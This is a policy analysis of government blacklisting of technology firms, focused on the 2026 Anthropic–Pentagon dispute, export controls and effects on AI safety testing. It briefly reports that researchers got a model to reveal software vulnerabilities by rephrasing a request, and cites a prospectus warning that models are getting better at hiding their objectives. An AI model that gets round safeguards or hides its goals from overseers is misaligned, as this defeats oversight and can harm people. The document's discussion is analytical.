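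The ban also shrank a source of information about attacks. Through the Kaspersky Security Network, customers' computers report suspicious files to the company and receive its verdict on them. BIS made Kaspersky shut this down in the United States. Even a small share of the market can matter here, because attackers who want to avoid notice often target very few machines. As an invented example, suppose attackers break into 20 American computers chosen at random, and 2% of all American computers report to Kaspersky. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

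$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

After the ban, Kaspersky has no chance of detecting an attack that hits only American computers. Other antivirus companies may still detect it, and Kaspersky will still see it if the attackers also strike elsewhere. The loss is therefore greatest for attacks that only Americans face, even though the ban was meant to protect Americans.

BIS tried to preserve some of Kaspersky's research by exempting its threat intelligence, training and advice, as long as these were purely informational. So an American bank can still buy a Kaspersky report on a group of hackers. But Kaspersky now has to write such reports without data from American customers' computers, and it laid off its American staff after the ban.

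### Zhipu's safety record before and after its listing

AI developers depend less on forums like FIRST, but they too need outsiders to find faults in their products. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that BIS blacklisted in January 2025, had seemed unusually open to this. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable.

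Zhipu missed the deadline, which came less than a month after its listing, but the listing may not have been the cause. The French company Mistral, which no government had blacklisted, missed the deadline too. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of Zhipu's main Chinese competitors, had not signed the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The index graded Zhipu a month before the listing and twice in the year after.

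| Company | Position on the Entity List in 2025 | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Listed in January | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not listed | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

The institute's grades don't show that the listing made Zhipu less safe than its unlisted competitors. Zhipu fell from a D to an F, but DeepSeek also received an F in July, and both companies had a D by December. The institute also changed its criteria between editions. The grades are a crude measure because they depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a developer could halve the computing time it spends on safety tests without getting a lower grade.

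The listing may also have disrupted little safety testing. Zhipu had no public testing agreement with the US government, and anyone can download GLM-4.5 and look for dangerous behaviour without Zhipu's permission. Outside testing is therefore much harder to block than it was for Huawei's base stations.

Telling Zhipu about the results could be harder. BIS's permanent exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies only to Huawei and its affiliates, so a researcher at an American company who finds a way around GLM-4.5's safeguards can't rely on it. Much of what the researcher would want to report probably isn't controlled technology, and US export rules generally don't cover published information. But a cautious employer might still tell the researcher not to write to Zhipu, for the same reason that suppliers turn down legal orders.

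A shortage of chips could harm a blacklisted company's safety work more than a lack of warnings would. Safety tests run on the same processors the company needs to train models and serve paying customers, and a company under pressure to keep up with its competitors may well cut the tests first. Zhipu's published record doesn't show whether this has happened.

### Anthropic's work with government testers

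Anthropic had more to lose than Zhipu because governments were helping it test its models. In August 2024 it signed an agreement giving the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after their release. Britain's equivalent also tested Anthropic's models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, helped the company assess whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information.

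The nuclear agency would be the hardest of these partners to replace. Anthropic can hire experts in hacking or biology, but much of the information needed to judge whether an answer about nuclear technology is dangerous is secret. Without officials who have access to that information, Anthropic's staff could not reliably tell a harmless mistake from a useful instruction.

President Trump's February ban on federal use of Claude, read literally, also covered testing, because testing a model requires using it. But Judge Lin blocked the ban after four weeks, and the designation left in place does not stop the Commerce Department or the nuclear agency from testing Claude.

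Officials may still have avoided Anthropic, as some contractors did. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the nuclear work is classified and government testers don't publish everything they do. One could compare the safety reports that Anthropic released with its models before and after March. If the later reports name fewer government testers or describe shorter tests, the dispute may have done harm that does not appear in the company's revenue.

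The June order interfered with safety work more directly because it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from testing two of the company's models. Unless the government made an exception, the order also excluded any British officials who wanted to test them.

Anthropic also uses its models to do safety research, and says in its stock market prospectus that they "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A researcher who loses access to a model may therefore lose both the system they were testing and the tool they were using to test it. The order was brief and left older models available, so it probably delayed this work without doing lasting damage. A permanent rule of the same kind would be far more serious, because Anthropic would have to exclude foreign staff from safety research on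 its best models or hold back those models.

### Did the dispute change Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety commitments in early 2026, but the designation can't have been the cause because it came later. On 24 February, the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, even if its competitors carried on. The new version dropped that unilateral promise.

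The designation came a week later. Hegseth's threats are also an unlikely explanation, because a company could hardly rewrite such a policy in a day, though the dispute had been going on for months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the reason was competition and that it made little sense to stop alone while others raced ahead. Anthropic would prefer this explanation to having given in to the Pentagon. But it also fits what the company did two days later, when it refused the Pentagon's demand and kept the two restrictions that officials actually objected to.

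The prospectus likewise gives other reasons for concern about safety work. According to Nolan, it warns that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models follow their intended goals, because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives and behaviour. The harm it describes from the Pentagon dispute is commercial, in that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan covers five topics from about 94 pages of risks, so the filing may contain more on the dispute's effects. Still, a company suing the government over its losses has good reason to mention any damage to its safety work that it can show.

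Money has not been an obvious constraint either, given how fast Anthropic grew in 2026. But revenue growth doesn't guarantee growth in safety work. The best evidence would be how many people and how much computing power the company assigned to safety before and after March, compared with the same figures for OpenAI or Google.

### Could exclusion improve safety work?

A blacklisted firm might work harder on safety because it has to win back suspicious customers and officials. Huawei's record in 2020 offers some support for this. As US sanctions tightened, it fixed the vulnerabilities the British centre reported. It also worked with the phone companies to update or replace outdated circuit boards, raising the share completed from 17% to 52%.

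However, the British inspections explain this progress better than the American listing does. The NCSC had demanded these repairs, the testers in Banbury could check them, and Huawei wanted to keep the British phone companies that were still its customers. Better code would probably not have got Huawei off the Entity List, because BIS had listed it over alleged violations of US law and risks to national security. In 2018, before the listing, Huawei had also announced its $2 billion plan to improve its software engineering.

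After the federal ban of 2017, Kaspersky tried to prove itself by opening centres where governments and business customers could inspect its source code, and by moving some customers' data to Switzerland. BIS still banned it, mainly because it was concerned that Russia could give the company orders, a risk that inspecting code can't rule out. A firm has a much stronger reason to improve its safeguards if officials will relent once testers have confirmed the improvement.

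The Pentagon's action against Anthropic created nearly the opposite incentive, because the company could have avoided the designation by removing restrictions. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, warns in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* that companies "may hesitate to develop safety or ethical guardrails" if this could exclude them from government work. This is a plausible prediction, but only a prediction. Her colleague Usama Fayyad predicted in the same article that Anthropic's business with other companies could collapse until the dispute ended. That collapse did not happen, although Lin's order removed much of the danger.

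OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is early evidence that the effect on other developers may be limited. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but reportedly still obtained restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. These restrictions sound much like the ones Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also arranged for its own engineers to work inside the Pentagon. But the contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could refuse a lawful request that violated the restrictions.

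In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Rosen quotes, the Pentagon wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A developer that wants military contracts may therefore keep its safeguards but stop defending them in public, which would make it harder for other customers and independent researchers to learn what the safeguards are.

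## Where the lost business and capability go

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from Anthropic's American competitors, which accepted looser limits than Anthropic did. Foreign customers also had reason to leave after two Claude models went offline in June, but no published data show that many did.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the posts against Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may use its models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the standard Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's prohibitions.

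The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than that list. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren points out in her July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026) that no law forbids the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, but in the published clauses only the weapons directive carries a version date. Anthropic's prohibition did not depend on any of these rules.

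OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in data centres, behind OpenAI's own safety filters, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This setup probably rules out a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing its radio link, but not a weapon that receives its targets from a data centre over a working link. Protection against the second kind of weapon depends on the filters and the OpenAI staff who work with the military.

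The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This covers much of what worried Anthropic, since Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. But the ban may not cover information about Americans that analysts pick up while tracking a foreign target.

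OpenAI's agreement was narrower than Anthropic's arrangements in one respect. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, whereas American intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with its security case against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary behind that case, feared that Anthropic could change Claude during an operation, although the company cannot alter a model it has already delivered. OpenAI runs its models itself and can update their filters while the military is using the models, so the Pentagon gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had.

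### Did other suppliers accept wider uses?

Google went further than OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported that in late April Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to the wording relayed in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI claim the same red lines.

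Google still turns down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. But choosing which projects to bid for gives a company little say over how the military uses a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model.

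| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | Refused "all lawful uses" | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban on mass surveillance | No remote control after delivery |
| OpenAI, February–March 2026 | All lawful purposes | Ban only where rules require human control | Ban on deliberate surveillance | OpenAI runs and updates them |
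| Google, April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | Google adjusts them on request |
| The other six, May 2026 | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The competitors accepted wider uses than Anthropic did, at least on paper. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the government gave one competitor the same protections it had denied another. That overstates the similarity, because OpenAI's weapons clause restricts a use only where the rules do. But nobody outside the talks knows whether Anthropic could have had OpenAI's terms. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer them to every developer, and Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight companies had received language that he never offered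 Anthropic.

### How the Pentagon moved its work

The military was still using Claude in late April, two months after President Trump's order to stop. On 15 June, three days after the export-control order against Anthropic's newest models, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Roytburg (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. The figure is hard to interpret because a "workflow" could be anything from drafting emails to analysing satellite images.

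The Pentagon then widened its choice of models. Its GenAI.mil platform offered Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT or xAI's Grok until the end of August, when both joined it, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). About 3 million military and civilian workers gained access to ChatGPT and Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

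Classified systems took longer. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven, the military's system for analysing intelligence, had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story carried in Prensa Libre, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Replacing Claude had taken about seven months.

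Michael thinks the military is better off after the switch. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. But he helped bring about the switch, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said it took 20 minutes to do with Claude what took four hours on government systems. That is weak evidence for Claude, because the official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, which couldn't build agents or connect to an inbox.

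Some of this work would have moved to competitors even without the designation, though probably not all of it. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake regardless of any dispute, and xAI had reached its own agreement for classified systems days before the government acted against Anthropic.

### Foreign customers after the June shutdown

The June order gave foreign customers a stronger reason to leave than the Pentagon dispute had. Officials were alarmed because Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without the rephrasing. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to remove the capability, since a customer could have switched to OpenAI and still had it.

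*US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that political leaders in Europe and Canada were alarmed. But the immediate disruption was small. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, 2026) pointed out that the models had only just become available, so probably no European company had yet built its business around them.

Much of the discussion about customers leaving was prediction. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought foreign customers might gradually move to models built in their own countries, but also that Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that France's Mistral still trailed the American developers, and that 43% of respondents in a survey put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, meaning control over their own technology. Companies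 with those priorities may keep using American models even if they object to Washington's actions.

Anthropic's sales don't settle the matter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, gives the figures from its stock market filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

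Revenue growth slowed in the quarter after the shutdown, both as a percentage and in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Some foreign customers may have left or bought less, but Anthropic's shortage of computing power could also explain the slowdown, and these totals combine American and foreign customers. Revenue still grew by nearly half in those three months, which rules out a mass departure.

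Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and damage the company's reputation with customers (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). This warning doesn't show that any customers left.

Anthropic could use its billing records to estimate how much business it lost because customers feared another order. American and foreign customers lost access to the two models at the same time, but foreign customers had more reason to expect that a future order would cut off only them. If their spending grew more slowly than that of similar American customers after 12 June, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of that loss.

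### Open-weight models as a way out

A European company that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is still exposed to the risk of US government action. It can avoid much of that risk by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. Once the company has a copy on its own machines, no government can switch that copy off remotely.

The best of these models are Chinese. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months in early December 2026. The gap can be wider for particular tasks. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters to companies that used Fable 5 to find flaws in their own code.

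*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses an earlier and different measure, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Customers give up less by leaving as the gap narrows. In mid-2026, though, a company still had to weigh the certainty of losing a few months' progress against the possibility of another shutdown. If it left, it would also need its own hardware and engineers, or a cloud provider it trusted to run the model.

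Such a move might not bring the Chinese developer any money, because a customer can often run a downloaded model without paying its maker. The developer would gain users and influence, but the revenue would go to whoever supplied the computing power. Entity List rules don't stop foreigners from downloading a blacklisted company's model. An American order against an American developer could therefore send users to Zhipu, which the United States has also blacklisted.

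### The excluding country's own suppliers

Some lost business doesn't move to a competitor at home or abroad. The American suppliers in the New York Fed study, for example, lost 8.6% of their revenue without finding other buyers. Whether such losses also weaken their research is disputed.

A study of 30 firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that export controls had not harmed innovation. The opposing argument is that technology companies fund the development of future products from current sales. A hypothetical chipmaker with revenue of $10 billion might spend 20% of it, or $2 billion, on research. If its revenue fell by 8.6%, it would have to either cut research by $172 million to stay at 20% or keep spending $2 billion, which would be 21.9% of revenue. A profitable company can easily keep spending for a few years, so both sides could be right.

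A sample of thirty firms is also small enough that a study could miss a modest loss, especially if demand for AI chips was raising the firms' sales at the same time. The patent studies don't settle the dispute either. American patenting held up overall in the affected fields, but the patents of blacklisted firms' suppliers lost value.

When a government blacklists a domestic company, far more of the suppliers and investors at risk are domestic than when it blacklists a foreign one. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Roytburg credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in one quarter. But if customers leave Claude, Amazon can keep some of the business because it also sells competing models through its cloud service.

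R Street predicts that if the government can punish a company for insisting on contract terms, investors will put less money into American AI and developers will spend more on lobbying. It offers no data for this, and investors have so far not pulled back from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's valuation was nearly $1 trillion in June, according to Roytburg, and Sacra puts it at $1.5 trillion after its shares began trading in November. Smaller developers could still be hurt, because they would find it harder to survive a ban or pay for a lawsuit.

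### Unlisted firms and research across borders

Capability can also move between firms in the same field, or disappear from the field. *Reinventing or Refining* (Qian, Hu and Yang, 2025) examines how unlisted firms respond when the United States blacklists others working on the same technology. They might move to a different technology or concentrate on what they already do well. The conference abstract gives no estimates, so the best available figure is still Cao and colleagues' finding that other Chinese firms in the affected fields filed about 7% fewer patents. If that is right, those firms did not take over the research that blacklisted firms had lost.

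The United States could lose ideas as well as sales, because many American inventions build on foreign science. To measure this, Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, started with research papers funded by the US National Science Foundation and followed the chain of later papers citing them to the nearest patent. He found such a chain for 360,419 papers, and the typical one had three steps and took about eight years.

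American scientists wrote 83% of the papers at the start of these chains, and Americans invented 62% of the patents at the end. But foreign scientists wrote 56% of the papers in between. Esposito then simulated barriers by randomly deleting citations that crossed the US border and rerouting each chain along the shortest remaining path to a patent.

| Cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in US patents | Chains ending in foreign patents | US chains per US paper along them |
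|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −11% | −7% | −9% |
| 100% | −16% | −64% | −50% |

Complete isolation would thus hurt foreign invention more than American invention, but the United States would need about twice as many of its own papers for each successful chain. With only 10% of the citations deleted, slightly more chains ended in American patents than before, because some that would have ended in foreign patents ended in American ones instead.

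These are simulations, and even the mildest models restrictions far more drastic than blacklisting one company. They also treat a blocked citation as a lost idea, although scientists can usually still read a foreign paper when they can't work with its authors. But citations don't capture the practical knowledge that people pass on in person, which is what a firm loses when its foreign researchers have to leave. The simulations are therefore more useful for judging broad limits on scientific exchange than the Entity List.

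### How a shift in revenue changes safety spending

A blacklisting can also change how much the whole industry spends on safety, even if total sales stay the same. Suppose revenue $R$ moves from a firm that spends a share $a$ of its revenue on safety to one that spends a share $b$. Total safety spending changes by

$$R(b - a).$$

The percentages in this example are hypothetical. If a $100 million contract moves from a developer that spends 8% of its revenue on safety to one that spends 3%, the industry spends $5 million less on safety. If the second developer spends 10%, the industry spends $2 million more. If the customer switches to a free open-weight model, the model's developer receives nothing and safety spending falls by $8 million. If some of the business disappears and only $60 million reaches the developer that spends 3%, safety spending falls by $6.2 million.

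Nobody can reliably estimate these shares for real companies. One developer may count training a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work, while another counts it as product development. Google might even count the work of an engineer who loosens its filters at the Pentagon's request as safety spending. Revenue is also a poor basis for comparison. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so even a large AI safety budget would be a tiny share of its sales.

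The formula also requires the share of an additional dollar that each company would spend on safety, which may differ greatly from its average share. A developer that plans its safety team a year ahead won't expand it after winning one contract, and a developer with ample investor funding may not lay anyone off after losing one.

The direct effect on spending of the Pentagon's move to Anthropic's competitors must be small, whatever the shares are. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and at its October rate of sales the company took in that much about every 11 hours. The move had a larger effect on the rules for military use of AI, because classified work once subject to Anthropic's two prohibitions now falls under its competitors' contracts.

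## When exclusion changes what a firm does

The Pentagon spent about seven months removing Claude from its work, and Anthropic kept its two prohibitions throughout. Whether the exclusion succeeded depends on its purpose.

### Three aims

A government may blacklist a firm to change its conduct, to deny it capability or to protect the government's own systems.

| Aim | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
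| Change conduct | Sandvine, a Canadian company, left dozens of countries | Anthropic kept its limits on military use |
| Deny capability | Huawei's AI chips remain years behind Nvidia's | Zhipu kept releasing competitive models |
| Protect systems | The Pentagon stopped using Claude | US rules made Huawei's equipment harder for British testers to check |

The aims of denying capability and changing conduct can also conflict. An exclusion meant to deny capability should last as long as possible, so officials have no reason to offer a way out. But to change a firm's conduct, they have to end the exclusion once the firm complies. A firm that suspects officials want to hold it back permanently won't do much to satisfy them.

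Removing a distrusted product from the government's networks protects them whether or not the maker reforms. So protection can justify removing Claude from military systems, but not Defense Secretary Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

A government may also exclude a firm to change how other firms behave, which can work even if the excluded firm never gives in. Before Hegseth's deadline, a senior defence official told Axios that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". Duffy cites this remark as evidence of retaliation in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Judge Rita Lin likewise concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors.

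### When a firm will comply

Let $p$ be the probability that complying ends the exclusion, $L$ the loss the firm would then avoid, and $C$ the cost of complying. The firm gains by complying when

$$pL > C.$$

Suppose an exclusion will cost a firm \$2 billion and meeting the government's demands will cost it \$600 million. If the firm is 80% sure that complying will end the exclusion, complying has an expected saving of \$1.6 billion, so the firm should comply. If it is less than 30% sure, complying will cost more than the expected saving.

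But the firm may also have a good case in court. If it thinks it has a 55% chance of getting the exclusion lifted without complying, then complying raises its chances by only 25 percentage points. That increase is worth \$500 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so the firm should fight. Strictly, then, $p$ is how much complying raises the chance of getting the exclusion lifted.

A firm also has less to gain from leaving a blacklist as it adapts to the restrictions. Huawei has already paid for a new operating system and new chip suppliers, so removal from the Entity List would be worth less to it now than in 2020. A government that wants to change a firm's conduct therefore has the most leverage soon after blacklisting it.

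Some harms of compliance are hard to put a dollar figure on, such as employees resigning or the government making a second demand. Anthropic told Lin's court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that means this may refuse almost regardless of the penalty, and officials can't easily tell beforehand whether a company means it.

### How seven exclusions turned out

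| Exclusion | Demand | Response | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, denial order, 2018 | Penalties, new leadership and monitors | Accepted | 3 months | Order lifted |
| Sandvine, Entity List, 2024 | Stop enabling censorship and surveillance of activists | Left 32 countries and began leaving 24 more | 8 months | Removed |
| NSO Group, Entity List, 2021 | No published exit terms | New owners and leaders | More than 4 years | Still listed in early 2026 |
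| Xiaomi, Pentagon list, 2021 | None | Sued | 4 months | Removed |
| Huawei, Entity List, 2019 | No clear exit terms | Replaced suppliers | More than 7 years | Still listed |
| Anthropic, export-control order, June 2026 | Fix a weakness in its safeguards | Built a fix and promised more cooperation | 18 days | Order lifted |
| Anthropic, supply chain designation, March 2026 | Allow any lawful use | Refused and sued | 9 months so far | Partly in force |

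ZTE had almost everything to lose, because the denial order had already shut down its main operations. The terms of the settlement were demanding but clear. ZTE had to pay \$1 billion and put another \$400 million in escrow, on top of the \$892 million in penalties it had already paid under its 2017 settlement, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. It had 60 days to pay the \$1 billion (Wilson Sonsini, 2018). It also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership and, for ten years, pay for compliance coordinators chosen by BIS (Thompson Hine, 2018).

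ZTE also had help from President Trump, who announced in May 2018 that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. A firm whose government had less to offer Washington might not have got a settlement.

ZTE had lied to officials despite the same threat in its 2017 settlement. A large potential loss is a weak deterrent if a firm doesn't expect to be caught. The 2018 agreement dealt with this by having the coordinators check ZTE's compliance in real time. For ten years, BIS could also reactivate the denial order.

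Sandvine makes equipment that monitors and manages internet traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company on the Entity List after governments used its products for mass censorship and to target human rights activists. *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (BIS, 2024) credits the company with new leadership, an ethics committee to vet sales and a promise to spend profits on protecting rights. It presents the case as proof that the Entity List can improve corporate behaviour. Sandvine (2024) said it was moving towards selling only in democratic countries.

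Sandvine's reforms were real, but BIS took the company off the list early, while it was still leaving 24 countries. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the changes but warned against removing companies prematurely. Early removal shows other listed firms that reform can get them off the list. It also removes much of the pressure on Sandvine to finish its reforms, although BIS could list it again.

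NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware that governments use to break into phones. BIS listed it in November 2021 because some of its customers had targeted journalists, activists and officials. Sandvine could drop its most troublesome customers and keep an ordinary network business, but NSO's business is secret government surveillance, so it would have to give up much more to reform convincingly.

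A group of American investors took over NSO in 2025 and appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. According to Calcalist's *NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover*, the move was expected to help get the company off the US blacklist. Friedman promised on his first day to work for its removal (Kahana, 2025, *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*). NSO then published a transparency report that promised respect for human rights but, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, gave no concrete evidence of it.

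NSO may be right that connections are cheaper than reform. The US Treasury has lifted sanctions on people linked to Intellexa, another spyware consortium, a move The Record called a stark reversal of the Biden administration's policy. If a change of president can end an exclusion, a firm has less reason to pay for compliance while the exclusion lasts.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, got off a Pentagon blacklist without changing anything. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A federal judge found this evidence too weak and blocked the measure in March, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the company in May. Five years later, an appeals court ruled that a similar Pentagon label had deprived Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors,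 of a legally protected interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that ruling in Anthropic's case.

Huawei never had terms it could meet to get off the list. Days after its listing, Trump suggested that he might include the company in a trade deal with China. Its removal would then have depended on concessions from Beijing, which Huawei couldn't deliver. Even if Huawei had satisfied most American officials, it would have needed a unanimous vote to be removed. It therefore made sense for the company to spend its money on replacing American technology.

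The condition fits all of these cases, but that is weak evidence for it. Nobody observed how each firm rated its chances of getting off the list, so almost any outcome can be made to fit afterwards. The condition is more useful for identifying exclusions that are unlikely to change a firm's conduct, because officials have offered no way off the list or because removal would restore very little.

If BIS took Zhipu off the Entity List, US export controls on China as a whole would still keep the best AI chips from the company. Washington therefore has little to offer Zhipu in return for something like better safety testing.

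### What makes frontier developers vulnerable, and what protects them

Like ZTE, frontier AI developers depend on a few suppliers, in their case for chips and data centres. They also sell through some of them. Anthropic's customers can reach its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the June order arrived, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to cut off the two models for "all users in all regions", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported. An order that stopped the big cloud companies from serving a developer could shut down most of that developer's business in a day.

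But a government that depends on a developer's models will hurt itself if it carries out such a threat. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. The official who wanted Anthropic punished also complained that disentangling its tools would be "an enormous pain". By April, other officials were planning to use Mythos. A company that sees this can reasonably expect any exclusion to be partial or short.

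This protection lasts only while the capability is scarce. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months, and a developer that falls behind its competitors loses its leverage while it still depends on cloud providers.

Private demand protected Anthropic better, since losing the Pentagon's business alone gave it little reason to yield, and Lin had blocked the wider boycott.

Courts offer less protection against export controls, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. That may be one reason Anthropic negotiated in June after suing in March. It may also have negotiated because officials were asking for something it could easily accept.

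Satisfying one department doesn't necessarily satisfy another. Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department in June, but in September under secretary Emil Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. A developer deciding whether to give in therefore needs to know which exclusion its concession would end.

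### Punishing weak safeguards and punishing limits

The government sought opposite changes to Anthropic's safeguards in its two actions against the company. In June, officials wanted Anthropic to make its models harder to misuse, whereas in February they wanted it to remove limits on what the military could do with them.

The June demand was easy to meet. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In more than 99% of cases, it stopped the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research.

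Officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government thus quickly changed the conduct of a company that had refused the Pentagon for months.

It is less clear how much safer the models became. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the new classifier blocked something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in making the original flaw look minor, but it also says government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The promise of earlier testing probably matters more, because it also applies to future models.

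Punishing weak safeguards can backfire too. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the models, and within days of their release nobody could use them. Another company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may now hesitate to write it down. Anthropic has since invited outside researchers to submit such flaws, but a reward for reporting won't help much if a minor report can take a product off the market.

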